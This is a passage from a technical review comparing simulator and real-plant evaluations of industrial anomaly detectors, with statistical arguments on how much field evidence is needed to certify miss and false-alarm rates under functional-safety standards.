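An earlier study supports the idea that many detectors did little more than alarm constantly on the simulator. In 2023, Hartung and colleagues compared 27 networks on Tennessee Eastman data, and eight of them, including an untrained one, had an F1 of exactly 0.9333. A detector that always alarms gets the same score when the base rate is 87.5%. Eight networks are unlikely to match to four digits by chance, so they probably flagged practically everything.

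The average F1 in that study was about 0.935, compared with 0.859 in the 2026 benchmark on the same simulator. The two studies used different versions of F1, slightly different sets of methods and different rules for choosing settings. Such differences can therefore change the average by almost 0.08, about a quarter of the reported drop between the simulator and the pilot plant.

The precision–recall areas are better evidence of a real gap between simulator and plant. On the simulator, the average method's area was about 44% of the way from random to perfect. On OME it was about 20% of the way, and on water and butanol it was no better than random. Only one of the 30 methods, a classical one, beat random scores on butanol.

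Even this result depends on the simulator's base rate. If that rate were 87.5%, the 44% would fall to 25%. The supplement also describes an entire run as faulty, although the fault begins partway through. If the labels follow that description, the simulator's advantage disappears. The benchmark shows convincingly that these detectors performed badly on the pilot plant but gives only weak evidence that they performed well on the simulator.

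### Neural networks against classical methods

Hartung and colleagues conclude that neural networks outperform classical methods on real data. The best network beat the best classical method in F1 on all three pilot datasets. In their summary, the best networks average 0.624 and the best classical method averages 0.562.

The first average uses the best of 26 networks for each dataset, while the second uses one classical method for all three. That method scored 0.433 on water, although PCA reached 0.463 in the supplement. The best single network averaged 0.590 across the three datasets, which reduces the networks' lead over the best classical method from 0.062 to 0.028.

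On average, the 26 networks scored slightly lower than the four classical methods, with an F1 of 0.529 against 0.549 and a precision–recall area of 0.36 against 0.38. *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (February 2026) concluded in its abstract that simple techniques such as PCA often do as well as more complex models or better. The June paper instead emphasises that several networks beat every classical method. Both statements fit the scores, but the second is useful to an engineer only if they know in advance which networks will do well.

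The simulator would have been a poor guide to choosing a network for the pilot plant. The network with the best average on the pilot plant, a forecasting model called LSTM-2S2-P, came 28th of 30 on the simulator. Its rank also varied within the pilot data. It came first on butanol and water but 28th on OME, so even one set of pilot data would have been a poor guide to another.

### One set of disturbances on two processes

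Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, removed one source of difference by applying the same disturbances to both processes. His equipment was an experimental loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 channels. The simulator was again Tennessee Eastman, with 53. He worked in these steps:

1. Take recordings of normal operation from each process, and train 11 detectors on them.
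2. Define each disturbance by what it does to a type of instrument, such as making a flow reading oscillate, and assign it to matching instruments on each process.
3. Draw the size of the disturbance from the range that each channel allows, at four levels of severity.
4. Write the disturbance into the recordings.
5. Measure the share of disturbed samples that each detector flags at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

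The nine disturbances represent attacks, and Blakely derived them from an analysis of how the sodium loop's controls could fail. Two need equipment the simulator lacks, so the table covers the other seven. It shows them at the second level of severity, where readings often leave their usual range but stay within the allowed one. On the sodium loop, a plain limit alarm caught almost nothing at this level. Each figure in the table is the detection rate of the best detector in its family.

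| Disturbance | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Sodium loop, classical | Sodium loop, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow readings | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Small set-point changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related channels shifted together | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
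| Sensor precision degraded over time | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

For the classical family, the simulator results carried over to the sodium loop for six of the seven disturbances. For the seventh, the detection rate was 100% on the simulator and 6% on the sodium loop. An operator could not have told from the simulated results which disturbance would be the exception.

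The neural family's average fell from 49% to 4%. Blakely also tested two families of detectors that learn how channels depend on one another, and their averages fell from 69% to 15% and from 83% to 29%. All these rates count individual samples, so a detector that flags 10% of a long disturbance may still give an operator a usable warning.

No family detected replayed readings on either process. Each reading looks normal because it is genuine. Only a mismatch with other channels or the time of day could reveal the replay.

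### A partly preserved ranking

Detection rates changed a lot between the two processes, but the ranking of the detectors changed less. Blakely measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.54 at the 0.1% budget, and about 22% of the pairs of detectors swapped order. Dropping the worst few detectors after testing on the simulator would probably have been a sensible choice for the sodium loop.

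The evidence that simulator results carry over to a real plant is thin. Randomly shuffling the detectors' names produced an average agreement as strong as the real one about once in 41 tries. When Blakely used only the second severity level, chance produced agreement that strong about 16% of the time. He claims a positive association but does not claim that it is statistically significant.

Changing the disturbance affected the ranking more than changing the process did. The median tau between rankings for two disturbances on the same process was 0.42 on the sodium loop and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with 0.60 for the same disturbance on different processes. This may explain why rankings varied so much in Hartung and colleagues' benchmark, where every dataset had its own faults. It also suggests that simulating the faults accurately matters at least as much as simulating the plant accurately.

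### Disturbances that change-point detection misses

Failures that result from how a detector computes its score do appear on a simulator. Change-point detection, one of Blakely's four classical methods, scores how fast each channel changes. If an attacker adds a constant to a reading, the difference between consecutive samples stays the same. On the disturbance that shifts related channels together, the method's ROC-AUC was 0.500 on the sodium loop, the same as guessing, and within 0.001 of that on the simulator at the three milder levels.

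A frozen sensor is even worse for this method, because a reading without noise looks unusually calm. On a disturbance that pins sensors at extreme values, the ROC-AUC was about 0.44, so the method ranked disturbed samples as less suspicious than normal ones more often than not. PCA separated the same samples perfectly.

Change-point detection had an ROC-AUC of 1.000 on four other disturbances, so an average over disturbances would hide both weaknesses. Operators who combine monitors should choose ones that measure different quantities, such as the level of a reading and its rate of change. Engineers can find such gaps by hand calculation or in a simulator before they install the monitor in a plant.

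### Weaknesses of the Argonne comparison

Blakely acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of simulation from the effect of the differences between a chemical plant and a sodium loop. He limited those differences by disturbing only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and the commands that affect them, not chemical compositions. But most of the detectors still used all the channels, including the simulator's composition readings.

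The disturbances on both processes are synthetic. They were added to finished recordings, so no controller responded to them. If a real attacker changed a set point, pumps and valves would react, and other readings would change too. It isn't clear whether that would make detection easier or harder.

He also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data. Normal data from a later month would probably cause more false alarms than the 0.1% budget allows. A flexible network can fit its training data more closely than PCA can, so this shortcut should, if anything, have helped the networks.

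Other choices may have hurt the networks. Every detector used the same configuration for both processes, and nobody tuned the networks' settings. The autoencoder compressed its input to four numbers whether it had 53 channels or 143, while PCA kept as many directions as it needed to account for 95% of the variation, so it adjusted to the larger plant. This difference alone might explain much of the autoencoder's poor performance on the sodium loop, though Blakely didn't test it.

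### Why the studies disagree about neural networks

Hartung and colleagues in Straubing favour neural networks and Blakely's results from Argonne favour classical methods, but each study included more methods from the family it favoured. Hartung and colleagues tested 26 neural networks and tuned their settings for each dataset, while Blakely compared two networks with fixed settings against four classical methods. Picking the best result from each family gives the larger family an advantage.

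F1 and detection rate at a fixed alarm budget can also rank monitors differently. At a base rate of 41%, a monitor that always alarms has an F1 of 0.58, but its detection rate at an alarm budget of 0.1% is zero because it always exceeds the budget. A network could therefore get the highest F1 by flagging long stretches around each fault and still be useless under Blakely's rules. Without detection rates at a fixed budget from the pilot plant, we cannot tell whether the top-ranked networks did this.

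The faults also differed. Those on the pilot plant developed slowly while the process was running, whereas Blakely created his by altering a recording of steady operation. He expects the ranking to reverse in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, because a fixed set of PCA directions describes one operating state and a network can learn several. He may be right, but that doesn't explain the disagreement, because Hartung and colleagues also used only steady operation.

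The disagreement is small when the comparison uses average results instead of the best ones. Typical networks did no better than classical methods on the pilot plant and did worse on the sodium loop. An operator with a steady process and little time for tuning therefore has good reason to start with PCA.

### Noise, slow faults and controllers

Hartung and colleagues attribute the gap to three differences between the simulator and the pilot plant. The first is sensor noise, which they put at about 0.1% in the simulator and 0.5% to 2% on the plant.

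Suppose a fault shifts a reading by 1%, and the threshold allows a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1%, the shift is ten standard deviations, and a monitor flags practically every faulty sample. With noise of 1%, the shift is only one standard deviation, and the monitor flags 1.8% of faulty samples. Averaging 25 readings would raise the detection rate to 97% if the noise were independent from one reading to the next. At one reading every 30 seconds, though, collecting 25 readings takes 12.5 minutes, which delays detection.

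Faults on the pilot plant also grew gradually, over 10 to 60 minutes. A monitor that alarms only when a fault reaches half its final size catches a sudden fault at once, but it misses the first 30 minutes of one that grows steadily for an hour, a per-sample miss rate of 50% for that hour. Hartung and colleagues rule out labelling errors as a cause because they know when each fault began and ended. But even with correct labels, the early part of a slow fault can't be detected, so an ideal monitor would still be scored as missing those samples.

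Controllers hide process faults much as they hide drifting sensors. When deposits build up in a boiler at the bottom of a column, the controller raises the heating power until the temperature returns to its set point, and the extra power is the only sign of the fault. A monitor for such a plant therefore needs the controllers' outputs as well as the sensor readings.

The contrast with the simulator is weaker here than Hartung and colleagues suggest. Their supplement attributes the ordinary variation in a normal run of the Tennessee Eastman process to feedback control, although they describe the process as often running without it. The supplement also describes a faulty run in which the pressure drops, overshoots and settles after some oscillation, which looks like the effect of a controller. Downs and Vogel's original list of the simulator's faults includes random variation, a slow drift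 and sticking valves, although Hartung and colleagues describe the faults as step changes.

Abnormal samples in the training data may be another cause. On the pilot plant, they made up 20% of the training samples for water, 24% for butanol and 4% for OME. If the detectors learned from these samples, they may have come to treat some faults as normal, as happened on SWaT with far less contamination. The average F1 was highest on OME, which had the cleanest training data, but with only three datasets this could easily be a coincidence.

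Hartung and colleagues list other limits that affect any study using the simulator. The standard test runs cover a single operating point, while real plants change load and product. The simulator's control system lacks the layers of optimisation that large plants use. Researchers have also tuned detectors on the same 20 faults for decades, so some high scores may reflect familiarity with the test.

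Neither study changed these factors one at a time. An easy first step would be to rerun the benchmark with 5 to 20 times more noise added to the simulated data. If the scores fell to the pilot plant's level after adjusting for the base rate, noise would be enough to explain the gap.

### Testing on a simulator of the same plant

A clean test needs a simulator and a plant that run the same process. It could work like this:

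1. Calibrate the simulator on a few normal runs of the plant.
2. Stage the same faults in both, with the same size, start time and duration, so that the base rates match.
3. Train one copy of each monitor on simulated data and another on plant data.
4. Set every threshold on separate normal data for the same alarm budget.
5. Test both copies on later plant data, and test the first copy on simulated data too.
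6. Repeat the test after adding the plant's noise to the simulator, and again after adding its controllers.

The gap between the first copy's results on simulated data and on plant data is the error from relying on the simulator. The second copy's results show how much training on plant data helps, and the repeats show which missing feature causes the gap.

Most of what is needed to answer this question now exists. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) introduces the glass distillation column, 1.5 metres high, that produced *NoBOOM*'s laboratory data. In *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of that column. They adjusted it to a single normal run, then simulated 115 of the 119 experiments using each experiment's starting conditions and control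 settings. They leave testing monitors to future work, but their results show where such a simulator can be trusted.

The simulator predicted normal runs well, including some at much lower heating power than the calibration run. Changes travelled up the column somewhat faster than in reality. For three staged anomalies, the match varied:

| Anomaly | Match with the real column |
|---|---|
| Heating power changed | Right shape and size of the response in the flows |
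| Share of liquid returned to the column changed | Right recovery, but the response was too small |
| Pressure raised | Right direction, but clear errors in the temperatures |

The errors after the pressure change arose mainly because Werner and colleagues left the pressure controller out of the model. This fits the view that including controllers makes a model more realistic, although the evidence is one anomaly in one run.

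The simulator could reproduce only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. It cannot represent foaming, sensor noise or sensor drift, so for experiments with those faults it shows what the column would have done without them. A monitor could detect every simulated anomaly and still fail on the other 35, which include everyday plant faults such as sensor drift.

### Can simulation alone certify an error rate?

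A supplier might offer a million simulated runs as proof that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of faults in the field. The argument against accepting this has four premises:

1. *An error rate belongs to a monitor and its data together.* The same monitor with the same threshold has different false positive rates on different normal data, as five detectors showed on SWaT.
2. *A simulator produces only the variation that its builders included.* Werner and colleagues' column never foams, because the model contains no foam.
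3. *The variation that is missing can change the error rates.* The classical detectors' rate of 100% for flow oscillations became 6% on the sodium loop.
4. *Nobody can measure the size of that change without data from the plant.* A simulator contains no information about how it differs from reality.

An error rate measured in simulation can't substitute for one measured in the field. The false positive rate in the field can exceed the simulated rate by up to the total variation distance between simulated and real normal data, the same bound that applies after a shift in operating conditions. A million runs would estimate the simulated rate very precisely but wouldn't reduce that distance.

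The evidence is weakest for the premise that missing variation changes the error rates, because both 2026 studies compared different processes. Still, the argument requires only that an unmeasured gap could exist, even if it is small or unusual. The premise that a simulator contains only what its builders included is more open to criticism, because engineers can feed recorded noise and disturbances into the model. This makes the simulation more realistic, but the recordings are plant data, so the simulator alone is still not enough.

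Under this conclusion, simulation alone cannot certify an error rate, but it can still be part of the evidence.

### What simulators can do

Hartung and colleagues note that severe equipment failures and cascading faults are hard or unsafe to reproduce even in a pilot plant. Nearly all the evidence on whether a monitor can catch a runaway reaction, for example, realistically has to come from simulation.

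A monitor that misses a large, sudden fault in clean simulated data will rarely catch a smaller, slower one in noisy data. A failure in a simulator is therefore stronger evidence of how a monitor will perform in a real plant than a success is. A failure still isn't conclusive, because the simulator can lack a cue that the plant would provide, such as a controller's reaction.

Using a simulator to rank designs is more doubtful. Blakely's ranking partly held on the sodium loop, but the best forecasting network on the pilot plant had ranked near the bottom on the simulator. A developer can reasonably use a simulator that includes the kinds of fault that matter to cut 30 candidates to ten, but not to pick the best one.

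Engineers can also validate a simulator for one stated use instead of in general. The simulated column seems good enough to test whether a monitor detects a change in heating power, since it reproduced the size and shape of the response to that change. It isn't good enough for faults that involve the pressure controller, and it provides no evidence about foaming. A useful check would be to run the monitor on matching normal data from the simulator and the plant. If the same threshold gives very different false positive rates on the two, the simulator can't yet support claims about that monitor.

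An operator can measure the false positive rate on the plant's own normal data, so there is little reason to estimate it on a simulator. Simulation is more useful for estimating miss rates on rare and dangerous faults.

A hybrid method adds simulated faults to real recordings of normal operation, much as Blakely did on the sodium loop. The noise and daily variation are then real, and the threshold can be the one the plant will use, but the fault and the plant's response to it are still artificial. Werner and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, in which a model learns to make simulated runs look like measured ones. This could supply realistic data on faults that nobody has risked staging, but it would need the same check against real faults before anyone relied on the resulting miss rate.

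## How much field evidence does an error rate need?

A plant can measure a monitor's false alarm rate within weeks, because false alarms are common and each one leaves a record. Measuring the miss rate can take decades, because it requires real faults or attacks, and a well-run plant may have only one or two a year.

### A month of shadow operation

In shadow operation, the monitor runs on live plant data and a computer records its alarms, but nobody acts on them. Suppose it raises 90 false alarms in 30 days, or about three a day. If false alarms occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{90}$, or 21%, and the true rate probably lies between 2.4 and 3.7 a day. Someone also has to confirm that each alarm was false, which takes 15 hours at ten minutes per alarm.

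The margin depends on the number of alarms, so a monitor that raises fewer false alarms takes longer to measure. One that raises a single false alarm a week would need 90 weeks to reach the same precision. An operator may need only an upper limit, though. If 30 days pass without a false alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten days, because a monitor with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of going that long without one.

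Clustered alarms make the estimate much less precise. If the 90 alarms came from 15 disturbances that set off six each, the plant has only 15 independent observations, and the margin grows to about 51%. Engineers can check for clustering by dividing the variance of the daily counts by their mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent alarms, and the margin grows with the square root of the ratio. A month of data also covers only the conditions that occurred in it, so a low alarm count in June is poor evidence about the rate under winter load or during start-up.

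Alarms are easier to judge before they are connected to the controls. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain why for safety monitors in self-driving cars. If the monitor only records its verdict, later events show whether the verdict was right. But if it brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, and the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, just as they would for a monitor that stops a pump.

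### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a monitor misses a share $m$ of events, independently of each other. It detects $n$ events in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, a record of $n$ events without a miss is strong evidence against a miss rate of $m$ or higher. The upper bound at 95% confidence is therefore

$$m_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Miss rate to show, at 95% confidence | Events needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses | Years without a miss, at two events a year |
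|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | about 15 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | about 150 |

Even a good monitor, with a true miss rate of 5%, has only a 23% chance of passing the shortest version of this test, which requires it to detect 29 events in a row. A plant that plans for 29 events will probably need more.

A recent deployment shows that a perfect score can mean little. Albaiz and Amsaad (2026), in *Fully Autonomous Z-Score—Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs*, used a microcontroller to monitor the current drawn by a household mini-fridge for 14 days. The monitor computed five features, including how long the compressor ran, and raised an alarm when they were on average more than 2.5 standard deviations from normal. Its precision and detection rate per event were both 1.00.

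The events were one thermostat change, two door openings of about 15 minutes each, and an unstated number of power cuts. A fixed rule caught the power cuts by flagging a compressor that stayed off for about an hour, so the learned score detected only the other three events. With $n = 3$, the upper bound on its miss rate is 63%. A monitor that missed half of such events would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

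The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. Fourteen days without one are consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 a week, and the monitor was still training on some of those days. Albaiz and Amsaad chose the threshold after seeing how normal and abnormal cycles differed, and they describe the results as a proof of concept.

### When the simple formulas fail

In this bound, $n$ is the number of independent events, not samples. If a monitor flags all 120 samples in each of three hour-long events, it makes 360 correct decisions, and setting $n$ to 360 would put the upper bound on its miss rate below 1%. But there were only three events, so $n$ is three and the bound is again 63%.

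Events that resemble each other cause a similar problem. Suppose 24 of 29 detected events were the same pump clogging repeatedly and the other five were all different. The record is good evidence that the monitor detects clogging, but for everything else the upper bound on the miss rate is 45%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that a long run without failures can even reduce confidence. If an assessor suspects that successive tests are correlated, a perfect record may mean that the software is reliable or that the tests were all easy, and the second explanation becomes more plausible as the run gets longer. Confidence suffers less if the software could have no faults at all, but it still has a ceiling. In their nuclear example, the assessor starts out 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. If the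 assessor also gave correlated tests a 10% chance (an invented figure), confidence could never rise above about 88%. A learned monitor can't plausibly be perfect, so its assessor needs varied events more than a long list of similar ones.

Some misses are never recorded because nobody notices the event. Suppose there are 20 events and the monitor flags 14. Staff notice half of the 20 by other means, including three of the six that the monitor missed. The record then contains 17 events and three misses, which gives a miss rate of 18% instead of the true 30%. The monitor missed three of the ten events that staff found themselves, so counting only those ten gives the correct rate. This works only if staff and the monitor don't tend to overlook the same events. Slow drifts are hard for both to detect, so the estimate will probably still be too low.

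The log should also separate false alarms from misses, because 91 failures could mean 90 false alarms and one miss, or the reverse. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that cautious statistics don't make up for the lost detail. In one of its scenarios, an assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further correct decisions, but an assessor who also knows its type may never do so. This is because the assessor might expect an adequate monitor almost never to fail in that way. The less detailed log therefore supports the more optimistic conclusion. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence, gathered beforehand, for the lowest realistic rate of each type of error.

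Updating the model can undo years of evidence. If engineers retrain a monitor every year and the plant has two events a year, each version is in service for only two events, so the bound never falls below 78%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that a bad fix can make a program worse without limit. An operator can recover some evidence by running the new version on recordings of earlier events, if engineers didn't use those events to retrain or tune it.

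Restarting the count after a miss and a fix can be lenient. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall Littlewood and Wright's argument that it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume the fix changed nothing. In their example, a claim that needs 4,602 demands (occasions on which the software must act) without a failure needs 9,229 in total if one failure is kept on record. If that failure came on the 100th demand, restarting the count would require only 4,702 in total.

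Evidence from earlier conditions can also count in part. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They keep the car's software fixed, so these numbers don't apply to a retrained monitor.

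### Other sources of events

An operator who can't wait 15 years can cause faults on purpose. Technicians could stage 29 harmless faults in a few weeks, for example by partly closing a valve or blocking the line to a pressure sensor. These tests use the real plant, with its real noise and controllers. But the resulting bound applies only to faults like the staged ones, and nobody will stage a dangerous one. Wheat and colleagues point out that some defects are hard to replicate and that artificial ones may differ from natural ones. Engineers also can't use staged faults to test how the monitor handles a type of fault that nobody has thought of.

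Injecting signals into live data is cheaper and safer. Software adds a drift or an offset to the monitor's copy of the data, while the controllers keep using the true readings. At 30 injections a day, 299 injections take ten days. Engineers can vary the size of the disturbance to find the smallest drift the monitor detects at low load, at high load and during start-up. As with Blakely's altered recordings, the plant never responds to the fault, but live injection at least tests the monitor under current conditions.

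Records of past incidents show how the plant actually responded. Ten years of archives at two events a year provide 20 incidents, and detecting all of them gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the miss rate. However, archives contain only the incidents that someone noticed. Many plants also store averaged or compressed readings, which can remove the brief changes that a monitor relies on, and equipment may have changed since the incidents occurred. If the incidents influenced the monitor's design, they are training data and can't be used to test it.

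In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controllers, network and monitor to a simulated process. This can reveal late alarms, lost packets and wrong units, and it shows how the controllers react to a fault. Because the process is simulated, the detection rate may not carry over to the plant. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that fast computers have made very long tests on emulated systems practical. These tests are limited by how far engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that decides which results are correct.

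Pooling sites increases the number of real events. Twenty similar pumping stations with two events a year each would supply 29 events in about nine months and 299 in seven and a half years. But the pooled miss rate is an average. If one of the 20 monitors missed every event and the others missed none, the pooled rate would be 5%, which meets a claim of "below 10%" even though one station is unprotected. The same sensor fault or software error may also affect all the stations at once, in which case 20 events provide little more evidence than one.

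It's also difficult to show that a new site belongs in the pool. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper makes this point about software development methods, which have no convincing measure of similarity. Even if all the cases are comparable, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees $n$ successes in $n$ cases should expect the next one to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If a supplier's monitor met its target at all of the first ten plants, the probability that it will do so at the eleventh is about 92%.

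### The limits of testing

The miss rates discussed so far are modest by the standards of safety engineering, where much lower failure rates have long raised the same problem. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for a time $t_0$ without failure should believe that it will survive a further time $t$ with probability

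$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten failure-free years is only 50%. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer needs a billion hours of testing without a failure. Fixing faults during testing helps less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In test data from a command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing raised the mean time to failure only 3.6-fold.

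In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated test times for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing faster than real time helps only when inputs arrive slowly in normal use and each test is quick. For example, if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli considered such cases exceptional, partly because someone has to check every answer.

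A miss rate of 1% is hard to verify for a plant monitor because there are too few distinct events to test it on, and more computing power doesn't help. The monitor can process a year of recorded data in hours, but replaying the year faster doesn't add events to it.

The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it. These papers are sometimes cited as proof of a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 per demand, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in 2011.

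### Combining prior evidence with field events

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of field events needed because they start from a prior, a statement of what the assessor believed before seeing the field data. In *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022) recommend these methods especially when there are few failures, because standard approximations are unreliable in that case. But the prior may contain more than the assessor can justify, because an ordinary prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and few people have evidence that detailed.

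In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. The 4,602 demands in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 example come from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. When they kept only three of the probabilities that this prior implies and assumed the worst about the rest, the same claim required between 39,000 and 47,000 demands.

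For a plant monitor, the beliefs could take the form used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Before field operation, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the miss rate is no higher than a goal $\varepsilon$. After $n$ events without a miss, the lowest confidence consistent with this belief that the miss rate is below a larger value $p$ is

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

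In the worst case, an adequate monitor is exactly at its goal and an inadequate one is just above $p$, which makes them hardest to tell apart. Suppose the goal is a miss rate of 2% and the operator wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%.

| Prior confidence in the 2% goal | Events needed with no miss | Years at two events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 19 | 9.5 |
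| 90% | 9 | 4.5 |

The zero-failure bound required 29 events for a similar claim, although its "95% confidence" means something different. Strong prior evidence saves ten years here, but when prior evidence is weak, the conservative method requires more field evidence than the simple formula. The 2020 paper found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Showing that they are as safe as human drivers would require 69 million miles without a death at 90% prior confidence and 476 million at 10%, compared with 275 million under the classical formula.

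A single miss changes the result sharply. If the assessor allows that an adequate monitor might never miss anything, one miss rules out that possibility and confidence drops to zero permanently. If the assessor can justify a minimum miss rate of 0.5%, one miss raises the 90% row in the table from 9 events to 39, or almost 20 years. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, so it could not show that this monitor's miss rate is below 1%, however many events the monitor detected.

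Simulator results can help set $\theta$. Suppose a monitor detects all of 10,000 simulated faults. Its miss rate in the simulator is then almost certainly far below 2%, and $\theta$ is roughly the probability that its miss rate in the plant is also below 2%. That probability depends on how closely the simulator's faults match the plant's, so more runs of the same simulator would not raise it.

The existing record doesn't justify 90%. Of the six disturbances that the best classical detectors caught completely on Blakely's simulator, five carried over to the sodium loop. If these count as comparable trials, the rule behind $(n+1)/(n+2)$ gives a probability of $(5+1)/(6+2)$, or 75%, that the next one will carry over. At that probability, the requirement would be 22 field events, or 11 years. Six disturbances are too few to make any such estimate reliable.

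The assessor also has to choose $\theta$ before seeing the field results. If engineers calibrated the simulator with some of the plant's incidents, those incidents have already influenced the prior, and counting them again as field events would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

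## What can an assurance case rest on, and what do the rules ask?

An assurance case combines claims, arguments and evidence to show that a system meets its requirements. According to Zhou and Chen (2025) in *E-LENS*, its central question is whether people can be sufficiently certain that the system is acceptably safe or reliable. The degree of certainty needed depends on the monitor's role in the plant.

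### Advice, supervision and protection

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469. India has adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI into usage levels according to how directly the AI affects a safety function, which is a function that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there.

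At level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make automated decisions. At A2, it is part of the system but makes no automated decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI used only during development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. TR 5469 doesn't assign levels to plant monitors by name, so the levels in this table are an interpretation.

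| Role of the monitor | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm | Likely level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operator | Other defences have to act | The operator loses time | C or D | Alarms per day in shadow operation, detection rates for common faults |
| Supervision of a learned controller | The controller keeps running in conditions it may not handle | The plant switches to a simpler controller | C, or A1 if safety depends on the switch | The same, plus tests of the switch and the simpler controller |
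| Protective function | An accident may follow | A healthy plant shuts down | A1 | Failure rate of the whole function, spurious trip rate |

When an assurance case rests on supervision, engineers have to test the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller together. If a trained model runs a pump and the monitor takes five minutes to notice trouble, the simpler controller has to take over from whatever state the tank has reached by then.

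TR 5469 also sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I, and extra methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no known methods were sufficient in 2024. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III, so some monitors have no accepted way to qualify for a protective role. The example scheme in TR 5469 allows AI that keeps learning in service only at level D, so a monitor that retrains itself on live data could not be given a role that affects safety.

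### Probability of failure on demand

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers estimate how often a hazardous event would occur without a safety function, decide what rate is tolerable, and work out how reliable the function has to be. They express this reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it has to act. The standards group these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act more than once a year, the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead.

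| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |

Suppose that without a safety function, a pump would drain a tank and damage itself once every ten years, and the owner can tolerate this once every 500 years. The safety function may then fail on at most one demand in 50, or 2%, which is in the SIL 1 band.

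A simple float switch could meet this target. If a device develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate $\lambda$, and technicians test and repair it at intervals of $T$, its average probability of failure on demand is about

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a failure stays hidden for half an interval on average. A switch that fails dangerously once in 50 years and has a yearly test has a probability of 1%. Testing it twice a year would halve that.

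### Why a recall of 92% isn't a failure probability of 8%

Jamshidi and colleagues' clock monitor has a recall of 92%. Recall is usually calculated over samples rather than demands, so this doesn't necessarily mean the monitor has an 8% probability of failure on demand, the measure used in the standards. A probability of 8% would put it in the SIL 1 band.

On SWaT, one ten-hour attack supplies 63% of the attack samples. A monitor with 92% per-sample recall might flag part of every attack and miss none, or it might flag all of the long attack and miss seven or eight of the other 35, about 21% of all attacks. An alarm that comes after the operator's deadline also counts as a failure on demand, even if it improves recall.

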